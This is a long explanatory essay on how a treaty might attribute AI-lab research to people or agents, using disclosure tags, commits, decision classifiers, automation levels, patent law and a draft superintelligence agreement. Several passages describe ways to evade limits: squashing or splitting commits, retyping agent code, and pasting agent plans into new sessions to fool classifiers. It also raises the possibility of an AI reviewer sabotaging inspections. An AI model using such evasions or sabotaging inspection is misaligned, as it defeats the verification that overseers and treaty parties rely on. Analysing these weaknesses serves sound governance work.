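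The guidelines set no numerical threshold for "meaningful" and tell contributors who are in doubt to assume that the guidelines apply. This is reasonable when the only consequence is writing a few sentences of explanation, but a laboratory close to its legal limit would resolve the same doubts in its own favour. The drafters might then add a percentage, but applying it would require counting lines or characters, which would raise all the disputes about pasted, moved and generated code.

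The kernel's guidelines call for much more detail than a trailer can hold. Contributors should explain which tools they used, which parts of the content the tools affected and how they tested the result. If they generated the code from a few short prompts, they should include the prompts. They should also mention if a tool found the problem that the patch fixes.

However, much of this information may never reach the repository. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post that strongly opposes the kernel's use of AI, quotes LWN's report that the Prague meeting preferred to put the information in the cover letter. Git does not store this letter, which is the email that introduces a set of patches. LPAR objects that when serious defects appear, nobody will readily be able to tell whether AI code caused them. The kernel's mailing lists are public, so a determined investigator could often match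 the emails to the commits. In a laboratory, the equivalent of a cover letter is the pull request description, and an inspector would need access to the hosting platform to read it.

Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reported on 16 October that the patch removing the tag had not yet been merged. The kernel's published guidance no longer contains the section on attribution.

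### Naming the responsible human

The kernel's developers kept the rule that whoever submits a patch must review all the AI-generated code in it, sign off on it and take full responsibility for it. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, defended the removal of the tag on the same grounds. Linux Stans reports that Torvalds expects contributors to understand what they submit, whatever tools they use.

In *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026) go further and treat the human who directs the work, and is responsible for it, as the author of the contribution, however much of the code an agent produced. They work at Idaho National Laboratory on TMAP8, a program that simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, moves through fusion reactor materials.

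The reason is that NQA-1, a quality standard for the nuclear industry, requires someone other than the originator of a piece of software to verify it. If the agent counted as the originator, the developer who told it what to build and corrected its mistakes could verify the work herself. If she is the originator, a second person has to check it, and Bhave and colleagues do not accept another AI agent in that role.

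They tried their approach on two additions to TMAP8. In one, an agent turned a published model of tritium release into code. It left out a term in an equation because the published paper was ambiguous, and only human review and testing caught the error. The other addition had no published model to follow, so the developer asked an agent to read about an experiment on tungsten with a thin oxide layer and suggest what might explain the results. The agent proposed two models, coded them and refined them against the data. Its recommended treatment of the oxide layer proved needlessly complicated and was replaced with a simpler one. The work took about 70 commits, some by people alone and some by the developer and the agent together. The developer is the author of all of them under the responsible-human rule.

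This is good for quality control because every change has an owner. In a survey of 239 software practitioners by Rahman and colleagues, 29.3 per cent chose unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-authored pull request, compared with 14.6 per cent for a human-authored one.

If a treaty used the responsible-human rule to define agent-authored code, however, it would have almost nothing left to restrict. A laboratory could put one employee in charge of a large group of agents, and all their code would count as the employee's. In the tungsten work, the agent suggested explanations, built models and tested them, which is a small example of the research that a limit is meant to cover. Bhave and colleagues say that a comparable addition once took an experienced contributor four or five days, while a developer who barely knew the physical model needed about six hours with an agent.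 They warn that this was not a controlled comparison, but if it is even roughly right, the rule would classify work that an agent had sped up severalfold as human work.

Apache's draft on author tags has a narrower version of the rule. It names the human as the author if they made the substantive creative choices, even if the AI wrote some of the code. It leaves open who the author is if the agent made those choices and the human only started the agent and submitted the result.

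Responsibility for code is also a poor guide to who wrote it, because it can pass from one person to another before anyone has changed a line. According to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), Claude Code wrote the implementation, tests and first documentation for a patch by Torvalds under his direction, and he ran the benchmarks himself. Reviewers found a fault, and Torvalds handed further development to Kiryl Shutsemau, another kernel developer.

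Bhave and colleagues avoid some of these problems by recording the AI's part separately. They require each commit to include data on how much AI was involved and in what way, and they require the repository to contain a log of the session. They found that AI-written summaries of these logs shortened or obscured the decisions the agent had made. A treaty could likewise require one entry for the person who answers for a change and another for what the agent did.

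The table compares the policies. None of them sets a percentage.

| Policy | AI help to disclose | Where contributors disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| Gentoo, since 2024 | None permitted | Not applicable |
| Kubernetes | Help in creating a contribution | Anywhere except AI trailers |
| Linux kernel, until October 2026 | Any contribution by AI tools, with no stated threshold | Assisted-by trailer |
| Linux kernel, now | A "meaningful amount" of content | Cover letter or commit message |
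| Apache's unofficial drafts | AI-generated code, with more detail if the AI's role was significant | Generated-by and Apache-ai trailers |
| TMAP8 | The degree and nature of all AI involvement | Commit data and session log |

### How researchers count agents' work

Researchers who study agents on GitHub have to classify huge numbers of changes without asking the people who made them. The largest collection is AIDev, which contains 932,791 pull requests by five agents from 116,211 repositories (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026).

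AIDev identifies agents' pull requests with a set of searches, which *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) lists. AIDev attributes a pull request to Devin if Devin's account opened it, to Codex, Copilot or Cursor if the branch name begins with the agent's name, and to Claude Code if the text credits Claude as a co-author. These labels apply to whole pull requests, so one from a branch named after Codex still counts as Codex's even if a person rewrites half of the code. AIDev misses an agent's patch if a person copies it to her own branch and leaves out the co-author credit.

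The author field would give quite different results. Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own accounts, while Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the developer who launched them (*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, 2026). *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports that these three agents account for 23,799 of a subset of 33,596 pull requests in more popular repositories, or 71 per cent. Relying on account names would credit all of these to people.

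*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) looks for a wider range of traces from more than 50 agents, including traces in commits and pull requests and files of instructions for agents. An instruction file shows that someone prepared the project for an agent, but not which changes the agent made. A companion paper, *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), estimates that 15 to 19 per cent of GitHub projects showed traces of agents by mid-October 2025. This estimate includes both projects with a handful of agent commits and projects in which agents had co-authored most commits. Users can switch the traces off, so the true share was probably higher. By June 2026, *Agentic Very Much!* (2026) found agents everywhere in a sample of new projects and concluded that agents had built a large proportion of them almost entirely.

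Rahman and colleagues needed a definition for people rather than a search engine, and they distinguish AI assistance from AI authorship. They define assistance as AI supporting a process that a human controls, and authorship as an AI system appearing to have produced a substantial part of the change. The distinction is useful, but the first definition depends on who controlled the work and the second on how much the AI produced. The edited draft fits both, because the researcher controlled the work and the agent wrote most of the code.

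Their survey avoids this problem by using perceived authorship, which classifies a pull request by who the reviewer thinks wrote it. This suits a study of trust, since reviewers act on their impressions. It would not work for a treaty, because two inspectors could form different impressions of the same change.

### What one label hides

If the researcher saves the edited draft of the geometry filter as a single commit, a rule based on AI involvement attributes the whole commit to AI, and the responsible-human rule attributes it all to her. Neither label shows that the draft had a serious error or that she found it. Under either rule, the label would be the same if she had changed nothing, or if she had written the filter herself and the agent had added a long set of routine tests.

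If a developer saves an agent's draft as one commit and her corrections as another, each can have an accurate label, but squashing the branch combines the commits. Tanna works on Renovate, a project that squashes its pull requests, so any use of AI in a pull request marks the whole pull request. Tanna therefore keeps pieces of work small and, where it matters, adds a sentence about what the model did. One commit message explains that Claude largely compiled a list of suspicious characters.

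A laboratory could also easily evade a numerical limit by splitting and combining commits. Suppose an agent makes ten commits and a person makes one, so the agent's share is 91 per cent. If the laboratory squashes the agent's commits into one and the person splits her work into ten, the agent's share falls to 9 per cent, even though the code is the same.

A treaty could require agents to commit their work before a person edits it, and forbid laboratories from squashing human and agent commits together. This would preserve the faulty draft of the filter and the researcher's correction as separate changes. It would require little extra work, since most agents can already make commits.

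Attribution by commit would not record what happens before an agent commits. In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) studied a 21,000-line program that Claude wrote entirely, in 210 commits. The commits alone would not show the 678 instructions that a person gave, or the errors that Claude's own tests caught before it committed, which affected 14.3 per cent of the times it generated code. A label for AI involvement would attribute every commit to Claude, while the responsible-human rule would attribute them all to a person who wrote none of the code.

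Before the kernel's developers gave up their tag, some tried to make it more informative. Brauner (2026) quotes a suggestion that contributors add a note on what the model did, ranging from translating the commit message to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Another developer, Konstantin Ryabitsev, had an agent add a short list of its tasks after the tag, such as design, code generation and tests. For the geometry filter, the list would include code generation in either case, but design only if the agent had worked out how to find the duplicates.

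## Attribution by decision

A treaty could attribute a change to whoever decided on it, regardless of who typed or committed it. Under this decision-based definition, work is an agent's if the agent made the planning decisions, meaning it chose what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. If a person made those decisions, the work is theirs, even if an agent wrote every line.

The argument for this definition is that research advances through choices of what to try and which results to trust. A researcher who wants a model to improve at geometry could try hundreds of changes but has the computing power to test only a few. If she chooses badly, excellent code won't help. One of the changes might be a filter that any competent programmer could write for her. But she still has to judge the result, and if she mistakes a lucky score for a real gain, the laboratory may put a useless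 filter into its next model.

Laboratories divided their work this way before they had agents. According to Anthropic, new employees carry out tasks that others specify, more experienced ones receive a goal and design the approach, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. Even if the newest employee typed most of the code, nobody would credit him with directing the research.

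OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people still set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

The definition also handles cases that are hard to attribute by line or commit. An agent that chooses fifty ablations and recommends dropping three components is the author of that research, though it adds no code. An agent that splits up an old file makes no research decision, so the filter inside still counts as human-authored. Squashing a branch changes nothing, because the same people and agents made the same decisions. The definition also fits one of the reasons for having a limit. People who choose each experiment and judge each result have regular chances to notice that something is wrong, and they lose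 those chances if agents do this instead.

### Sorting the decisions in a session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) shows how one might count decisions on a large scale. The study covers about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people worked with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic analysed the sessions using classifiers, here language models that read each session's transcript and answer a fixed question about it.

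The decision-attribution classifier lists all the meaningful decisions in a session, sorts them into planning and execution decisions, and attributes each one to either the user or Claude. Execution decisions include which files to change, what code to write, which programming language to use and which commands to run. The output for each session is the user's share of the planning decisions and the user's share of the execution decisions.

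Suppose the researcher tells Claude that duplicate problems may be hurting the geometry scores, and asks for a filter and a test on a small model. Claude decides to count two problems as duplicates if they share most of their wording. It also chooses where to put the filter, writes it and launches the test. The score rises, and the researcher asks for a second test in case the first result was luck. The classifier might list five planning decisions and attribute four to her: to look at duplicates, to filter them out, to test on a small model and to repeat the test. The fifth, how to recognise a duplicate, is Claude's. If Claude made all the execution decisions, the researcher's share is 80 per cent of planning and none of execution.

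On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions. The typical session would therefore count as human work if attributed by planning decisions, but nearly all of it would probably count as Claude's if attributed by lines of code.

Other measurements suggest that the classifier can tell whether users are directing Claude closely or loosely, though it might still misattribute many individual decisions. For each user prompt, Claude took about ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command. The number fell to about eight when users made more than 80 per cent of the execution decisions, and rose to about 16 when Claude made more than 80 per cent of the planning decisions.

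The study also provides some evidence that the user's direction matters. A classifier rated how expert each user seemed at the task. Novices reached "verified success" in 15 per cent of their sessions, where success had to be shown by hard evidence such as passing tests. For users rated intermediate or higher, the figure was 28 to 33 per cent, after adjusting for the kind of work and its estimated value. Each expert prompt produced about 3,200 words of output, compared with 600 for novices. Counting output would therefore tend to give an expert a smaller share than a novice, although the expert's guidance probably contributed more to the result.

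The 70 per cent figure does not describe an AI laboratory, however. The users included lawyers, managers and people in finance, and Anthropic left out non-interactive use, in which a program or another agent can run Claude with no one at the keyboard. The company says such use is a substantial share of activity. People presumably make far fewer of the decisions there, and it is the kind of use most relevant to a limit on automated research.

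### Automation levels

A session is only a short stretch of work, and researchers do much of their planning outside it, in meetings and messages. Automation levels cover more of this work because they describe a whole kind of task.

The scale comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Epoch AI is a research group that studies trends in AI, and O\*NET is a US database that breaks about 1,000 jobs down into tasks. Economists use O\*NET to study automation, but its tasks are too broad for AI research. One task, analysing problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, could describe almost anything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's list has more than sixty tasks, such as watching a training run for faults. The group split a task whenever AI might automate its parts at very different times. It took particular care over tasks that require taste, such as deciding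 whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will manage them.

Epoch AI rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. The examples in the last column apply the scale to the geometry filter.

| Level | Epoch AI's definition | The geometry filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | AI adds nothing | The researcher does everything by hand |
| 1, marginal | AI is occasionally convenient, but doesn't change how people do the work | She asks a chatbot for the name of a function |
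| 2, assists | AI speeds up parts of the task, and a human mostly drives and reviews everything | She writes the filter with autocomplete |
| 3, collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction, and a human makes the calls and joins the pieces | An agent writes the filter she described, and she corrects and tests it |
| 4, leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a human supervises, corrects and approves | She asks for better geometry scores, and an agent finds the duplicates, then writes and tests a filter |
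| 5, autonomous | AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement | An agent notices the weakness, fixes it and adds the filter to the next training run |

The important boundary for a decision-based rule is between levels 3 and 4. At level 3 a person still decides how to approach the problem, while at level 4 she states what she wants and the agent works out the rest. A treaty could define anything at level 4 or above as an agent's work.

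In September 2026, Anthropic adopted the scale, with the labels AL0 to AL5, for an index of how much of its research and development Claude has automated. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index alongside measures of how well the company oversees its agents and how it allocates computing power. The Chinese technology news site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model development tasks from a sample of internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted the tasks into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how the company carries out each kind of task and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

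Claude led about 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) also gives the August figure. None of the work was at AL5. According to IT之家, more than 90 per cent was at AL3 or higher, so at least 64 per cent must have been at AL3.

The threshold may exaggerate the sharp rise from February. If Claude was close to leading many tasks in February, a modest improvement could have moved all of them from AL3 to AL4 within a few months, even though people's part in each task shrank only slightly. The index can also miss a large change. If Claude took over most of the remaining human work on a task at AL3, the 26 per cent figure would not change until the task reached AL4.

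A treaty could use such an index to cap the share of tasks that AI leads, or to require people to lead certain tasks, such as choosing which experiments to scale up. But a level in the index describes how a laboratory usually does a kind of task. Even if Claude generally leads the search for faulty training data, a person may have found the duplicate geometry problems herself, so an inspector could not tell from the index whose work the filter was.

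The list of tasks also needs regular revision. Epoch AI points out that AI systems may not need to write memos summarising their findings, as human researchers do, and might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all. If a treaty fixed the list, agents could stop doing some listed tasks and take up new ones that nobody counted. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor its measurements, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early example of outside scrutiny.

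### How well models choose the next step

If a treaty reserved planning decisions for people, the effect on a laboratory would depend on how much better people are at making them. Anthropic tested this on sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude Code on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour, sending the session in a wrong direction before it recovered. It showed various models only the work before the detour and asked each what it would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the human or the AI had the better idea.

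Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51 per cent of the time. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, did so 64 per cent of the time.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher could have done better, so these figures don't show that Claude has better judgement than the company's researchers. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and there the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. The overall rate depends on how common each kind of moment is. Suppose the judge prefers a model's suggestions 64 per cent of the time at the first kind and 20 per cent at the second. If the two kinds were equally common, the judge would prefer the model's suggestions 42 per cent of the time overall. If researchers could have done better at only one moment in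 five, the rate would be about 29 per cent. Many real moments probably fall between the two kinds, so both results are only illustrations.

Another difficulty is that the judge had access to the outcome, including the time wasted by the researcher's detour. Nobody had tried the model's suggestion, which might have wasted just as much. At the strong moments, the same information favoured the researcher.

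The comparison between the two models is fairer, since both faced the same kind of moment. But with 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight or nine points, so chance could account for some of the 13-point rise. The result is still a reasonable sign that models are getting better at small research decisions. It also suggests that a laboratory would lose something by reserving those decisions for people, and would lose more as models improve.

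### A project in which people set only the direction

In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which agents made nearly all the decisions. The problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In this kind of experiment, the weak model's judgements serve as training material for the strong model. The weak model's own score is the floor. The ceiling is the score that the strong model gets when it trains on correct answers instead. A method's result is the share of the gap that it recovers:

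share recovered = (score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60 and the ceiling 80, for example, a method that scored 75 would recover three-quarters of the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent in roughly a week, or a score of 64.6 on that scale. The agents recovered 97 per cent, or 79.4. They proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with other agents working in parallel. They took 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing power.

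Anthropic notes that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The effort was also unequal, because two people working ordinary hours would have spent perhaps 80 hours on the problem, a tenth of the agents' time. But the agents designed every experiment. People chose the problem and created the scoring rubric, and Anthropic regards setting this direction as their only meaningful role.

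The project is hard to classify under the decision-based definition because planning decisions have three parts. People decided what to do, at least in the broadest sense, and what counted as done, while the agents repeatedly decided which approach to take. People did most of the planning if the three parts have equal weight, but the agents may have done most of it if every decision has equal weight, since they may have made hundreds of decisions and people made two. A treaty that classified this as human research would allow nearly any automation, provided that people set the problems, while one that classified it as an agent's research would have to treat the choice of experiments as more important than the choice of problem.

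Anthropic gives an argument for the second view in response to the objection that choosing problems, which people still do, matters most. It says great new ideas in AI, such as the Transformer (the design behind today's language models), arrive years apart. Most progress in between is incremental, as developers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If so, most progress depends on many small choices about what to fix and how, and agents can make more and more of them.

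This seems broadly right, but judgement remains important. Anthropic also says that people are still better at choosing which problems matter, deciding which results to trust and recognising a dead end. Each of these affects incremental work too, because a laboratory that scales up the wrong fix wastes computing power it could have used on a better one.

The definition has a limit. Suppose Claude never acquires good research judgement, and people spend nearly all their time setting directions while agents do the rest. Anthropic expects that each researcher would then steer far more work than before and that development would keep speeding up. People would still make every important decision, so a rule that restricted only agents' decisions would not affect this acceleration.

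### The comparison with patents

Patent law has long separated the person who has an idea from the people who carry it out. In the United States, an inventor is someone who contributed to the conception of an invention. In *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr Laboratories* (1994), a federal appeals court described conception as forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention as it will work in practice. The inventor must have a particular solution in mind, not just a general goal or a research plan, and it must be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive research.

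The case concerned AZT, a compound first made as a possible cancer drug. Scientists at Burroughs Wellcome thought of using it against HIV, and government scientists then tested it on the virus in human cells. The court held that, for five of the six patents, the company's scientists had conceived the inventions before they learned the results. The government scientists' work was skilled and valuable, but it only confirmed the company scientists' idea.

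In November 2025 the US Patent and Trademark Office applied this test to AI. Its guidance treats AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment or research databases, which cannot be inventors however much they contribute. When one person works with an AI system, the question is whether that person conceived the invention. The guidance replaced a February 2024 version, which used a test for joint inventors and required the person to have made a significant contribution. Under that version, a person who only gave a problem to an AI system was not an inventor, but someone who designed a prompt to draw out a particular solution might be.

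The conception test gives sensible answers for the geometry filter. If the researcher asks an agent to raise the geometry scores, she has stated a goal, and the agent conceives the solution. If she says that the training data may be at fault, she has narrowed the search but has no solution. If she asks for a filter that removes problems identical except for the letters on their diagrams, she has conceived the solution, and the agent needs only ordinary programming skill to write it. The test depends on how specific her idea was when she handed over the work, which is easier to judge than how important it was.

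Under patent law, no one can patent something an AI system produces if no person conceived it. A treaty could also take this approach and count an experiment as an agent's unless a person had formed a specific idea of it beforehand. Because conception happens in someone's mind, US courts look for evidence beyond the inventor's word, traditionally a dated laboratory notebook. A message in which the researcher describes the filter before any agent mentions it would serve the same purpose.

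But patent law usually applies the test to one finished invention, and only when someone disputes it. The Patent Office normally presumes that an application names the right inventors, and leaves rivals to challenge a valuable patent in court. A laboratory runs thousands of experiments that its rivals can't see, most of them failures that nobody would patent. The test also fits exploratory work poorly. If an agent tries 200 settings and keeps the one that works best, neither the agent nor the researcher may have had a definite idea of the answer before seeing the results.

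### What counts as one decision

A count of decisions depends on which choices are included and where one decision ends and the next begins, so raters could defend different counts of the same session. By one count, the researcher made four of the five planning decisions in the session described earlier, or 80 per cent. A second rater might merge three of hers, since looking at duplicates, filtering them and testing the filter are all parts of one plan. She would then have two of three, or 67 per cent. A third rater might keep her four but add three choices that Claude made without comment: how large the test model should be, how long to train it and which scores to compare. Her share would then be four of eight, or 50 per cent.

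Silent choices are a particular problem because agents make many of them. When a person tells an agent to run a test, the agent must settle dozens of details the request leaves open. Most don't matter, but a poorly chosen set of test questions, for example, could make a useless filter look good. Choices that someone discussed are easier for a transcript classifier to list than choices nobody mentioned. This probably biases attribution toward the person, who has to put her decisions into words for the agent to follow them.

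Decisions are also part of larger decisions. A company decides to improve its model at mathematics, a team picks geometry, a researcher picks the training data and an agent picks out the duplicates. Such a chain always has a human decision near the top, because a person started the work or bought the computers, and an agent's decision near the bottom. A treaty therefore has to name the level at which it assigns authorship, such as the choice of each experiment.

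The line between planning and execution can be just as uncertain. The two digits that the researcher corrected in the edited draft might set how similar two problems must be before the filter removes one. If she had told the agent in advance to remove only problems that are at least 95 per cent similar, a rater would probably call this planning, because it sets part of the approach. The same decision looks like execution when she makes it by changing 60 to 95 in the code.

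Once the decisions are listed, the definition must specify how much each one counts. Equal weights are simple, but they let many minor choices outweigh an important one. The method of averaging also matters. Suppose a user makes both of the two planning decisions in one session and 8 of 20 in another. Averaging her shares from the two sessions gives 70 per cent, while pooling the decisions gives 10 of 22, or about 45 per cent.

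Ideally, each decision would be weighted by how much it changed the result. This is usually impossible to know, because finding out would mean repeating the research with the opposite choice. A decision's importance may also become clear only much later, as when a researcher decides to check an odd score and discovers that the test was faulty.

Weighting each decision by the computing power it commits is more practical, because laboratories already track computing power and it relates to what a treaty would be meant to control. But this weighting favours whoever makes the largest decisions. If agents choose 200 small experiments of one unit of computing power each, and a person decides on a full-scale training run of 10,000 units, the person's share is 0.5 per cent by number of decisions but 98 per cent by computing power, even though the agents may have discovered everything that made the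 large run worth doing.

### Choosing from an agent's list

An agent often suggests several options and a person picks one. The researcher might ask how to improve the geometry scores, receive five proposals and choose the filter. The classifier in the Claude Code study assigns each decision to either the user or Claude, so it would have to credit this choice entirely to one of them or list it as two decisions.

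The researcher has a good claim to credit. The agent may have listed one promising idea among four poor ones, and telling them apart can be the hardest part of research. She can also reject the whole list. If she chooses the filter because she remembers seeing repeated problems in the data, she adds knowledge that the agent lacked.

On the other hand, the agent did most of the narrowing down. Suppose a thousand experiments were worth considering, and the agent ruled out 995 of them and the researcher ruled out four. Counting how many times each of them halved the number of options gives the researcher more credit. Going from 1,000 to five takes between seven and eight halvings, and going from five to one takes a little over two, so she still did less than a quarter of the narrowing. No laboratory could count the possible experiments, and some rejections are much harder than others, but the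 example shows why crediting the whole decision to the person who made the final choice would be too generous.

Patent law offers a helpful comparison, though it doesn't settle the matter. The Patent Office's 2024 guidance, since withdrawn, said that a person who merely recognises the value of an AI system's output is not necessarily an inventor, especially if that value would be obvious to others in the field, but that someone who significantly changes the output may be one. A treaty could still use this distinction. The idea is the agent's if the researcher picks the filter as proposed, but she has contributed to it if she combines the filter with another proposal or changes what it removes.

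Perhaps the best solution is to record both who proposed the experiment and who selected it. In the tungsten work at Idaho National Laboratory, the record would show that the agent proposed both models, although the developer had asked for explanations and was responsible for the result. A treaty could then restrict research that agents both propose and select, and set a looser limit on research that agents propose and people select. The drafters would still have to decide how to treat a researcher who asks for one proposal at a time and accepts each one, since she never has a list to choose from.

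### Whether raters agree

There is little evidence so far that two inspectors attributing the same work by decision would reach the same answer, as they should under a good definition. Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective and invites others to find better ways to rate. Close direction at level 3 differs from a high-level request at level 4 in degree, and a laboratory near its limit would have an incentive to describe its requests as detailed.

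Anthropic compared some of its classifiers' results with data that its software records automatically. For example, more than 90 per cent of the sessions that a classifier labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. This is weaker support for the attribution of decisions, because software can easily record whether code changed but not who had the idea for the change. Anthropic also reports that its classifiers agree with a strong reference model on most sessions.

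A majority can be a low standard. Suppose two raters each attribute 80 per cent of execution decisions to Claude. If they did so at random, they would both choose Claude 64 per cent of the time and both choose the user 4 per cent of the time, so they would agree on 68 per cent of decisions by luck. Statisticians often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

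If the raters agreed on 75 per cent of decisions, kappa would be (0.75 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32, or about 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A treaty should therefore require agreement well above chance, and specify the required level for each kind of decision.

Agreement between two models would also be less reassuring than agreement between people with different interests. Models with similar training may make the same mistakes, and Anthropic used models to grade its own model's work in both the Claude Code study and the automation index. Human raters are not an easy substitute, since Anthropic says the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as the correct answer. A person reading the transcript of a day's work may miss where an agent first suggested an idea that the researcher later adopted.

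A transcript can be misleading about who made a decision. A researcher could ask an agent for a plan in one session, then paste the plan into a new session as her own instructions. She might do this innocently, because people often start a new session when the old one gets too long. A classifier that read only the second session would attribute every planning decision to her. To catch the error, a rater would have to see both sessions and notice that the text was the same.

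These problems would be smaller if the treaty covered only a few decisions and named them in advance. For instance, it could require the people and agents involved to record, at the time, who proposed and who selected each experiment above a certain size, and who judged the results of any change that went into a full-scale training run. Raters would then not have to extract every meaningful decision from a long transcript. But the treaty would have to leave out most small experiments, and agents could go on choosing thousands of them.

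## Restricting the research itself, whoever writes the code

Counting lines, labelling commits and tracing decisions all require someone to find out who did the work. A treaty could avoid this by listing the research it forbids and applying the list to everyone. A laboratory that developed a forbidden training method would then break the rule whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

The main argument for this approach is that a training method has the same effect whoever invented it, so a model would be about as dangerous whether agents or people wrote its training code. A test of authorship also gives laboratories a reason to have staff retype an agent's code, split their own commits or paste an agent's plan into a new session as instructions. These tricks could keep a laboratory under a limit while its research continued much as before. They don't help against a list of forbidden methods,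 because the method would still be in the code.

### The draft agreement

The most detailed rule of this kind comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The paper proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone can do so safely. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

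Limits on computation would not work for long by themselves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year as methods improve. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10²² operations could produce a model that needs 10²⁴ today. The agreement lets people keep up to sixteen H100s, a common type of AI chip, outside monitored facilities. Those chips would take about two years to complete the larger run and about a week to complete the smaller one. A single invention can also bring a large drop. By one estimate, the Transformer cut the computation required by a factor of 7.2, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

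Article VIII of the agreement therefore restricts research as well. It covers training methods that would significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose AI toward superintelligence, dramatically reduce the computing power required, work outside monitored facilities, or evade the limits on computation. It also covers advances in making AI chips and in designing more powerful or efficient ones. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, remains legal as long as it doesn't advance general capabilities.

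An international technical body would run the agreement, and its Research Controls division would classify each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Controlled research could continue, but the state where it takes place would have to monitor it and let the division review it. States could not carry out prohibited research and would have to prevent anyone in their jurisdiction from doing so. They also could not assist it elsewhere, for example by funding, teaching or publishing it.

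Every member state would have a representative in the division, which would interpret the definitions and answer researchers' questions about them. The division could also change the definition of restricted research and move the boundary between the two classes, under a procedure in Article III. Some such power is necessary because a list written today would miss methods nobody has invented yet. But a laboratory could then begin a project legally and have to stop a year later.

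Article VIII applies equally to human and agent code because it doesn't mention authorship. A state must prevent prohibited research "by any entity within its jurisdiction", and a laboratory is such an entity whether it assigns the work to an employee or to an agent. Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. It restricts information about making nuclear weapons from the moment the information exists, even if someone in the private sector discovers it by accident. US courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive* from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

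Under Article VIII, the geometry filter has the same status whether the researcher typed it with autocomplete, corrected an agent's draft or had a colleague approve an agent's pull request. Splitting up the old file is not research. These results are simpler than any that attribution gives, but it is unclear whether the article restricts the filter at all. The filter makes a general-purpose model slightly better at one subject, which is hardly a significant step toward superintelligence. A thousand such improvements might add up to one, and Anthropic argues that most progress consists of small improvements. A laboratory could make all thousand if the division judged each change separately, but judging them together would require the division to restrict nearly all work on general-purpose models.

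The rule is also far broader than a limit on automation, because it would stop people from doing most of the research that frontier laboratories exist to do. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but justify it by the risk of human extinction. Someone who worries mainly about agents speeding up research might not accept such a broad restriction.

### Reviewing code, training runs and data

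Scher's later paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), lists 28 ways governments might check compliance. Several involve examining what a laboratory's code does, regardless of who wrote it.

One is automated code review, in which an AI system would screen all the production and research code at organisations likely to do restricted research, and perhaps their experiment logs and documents too. It could report only what matters for compliance, such as that a file contains a new training algorithm, without showing the algorithm to human inspectors. This would ease the secrecy problem, but inspectors would still need to know that the review took place every time and covered all the code. They would also need to trust that the AI reviewer was good at the task, resisted attempts to trick it and had no tendency to sabotage the inspection.

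Another check would come before a laboratory trains a model on a large, monitored group of chips. The laboratory would submit its training code, and reviewers would confirm that any method relevant to frontier AI was already known. This could prevent a new algorithm from being used at scale even if inspectors missed its invention. A covert team might invent a better algorithm using a few hidden chips, but it would need far more computing power to get the full benefit, and most of that is in monitored data centres, where reviewers would notice the new method. The check would fail if the team had a large secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem for any restriction on research.

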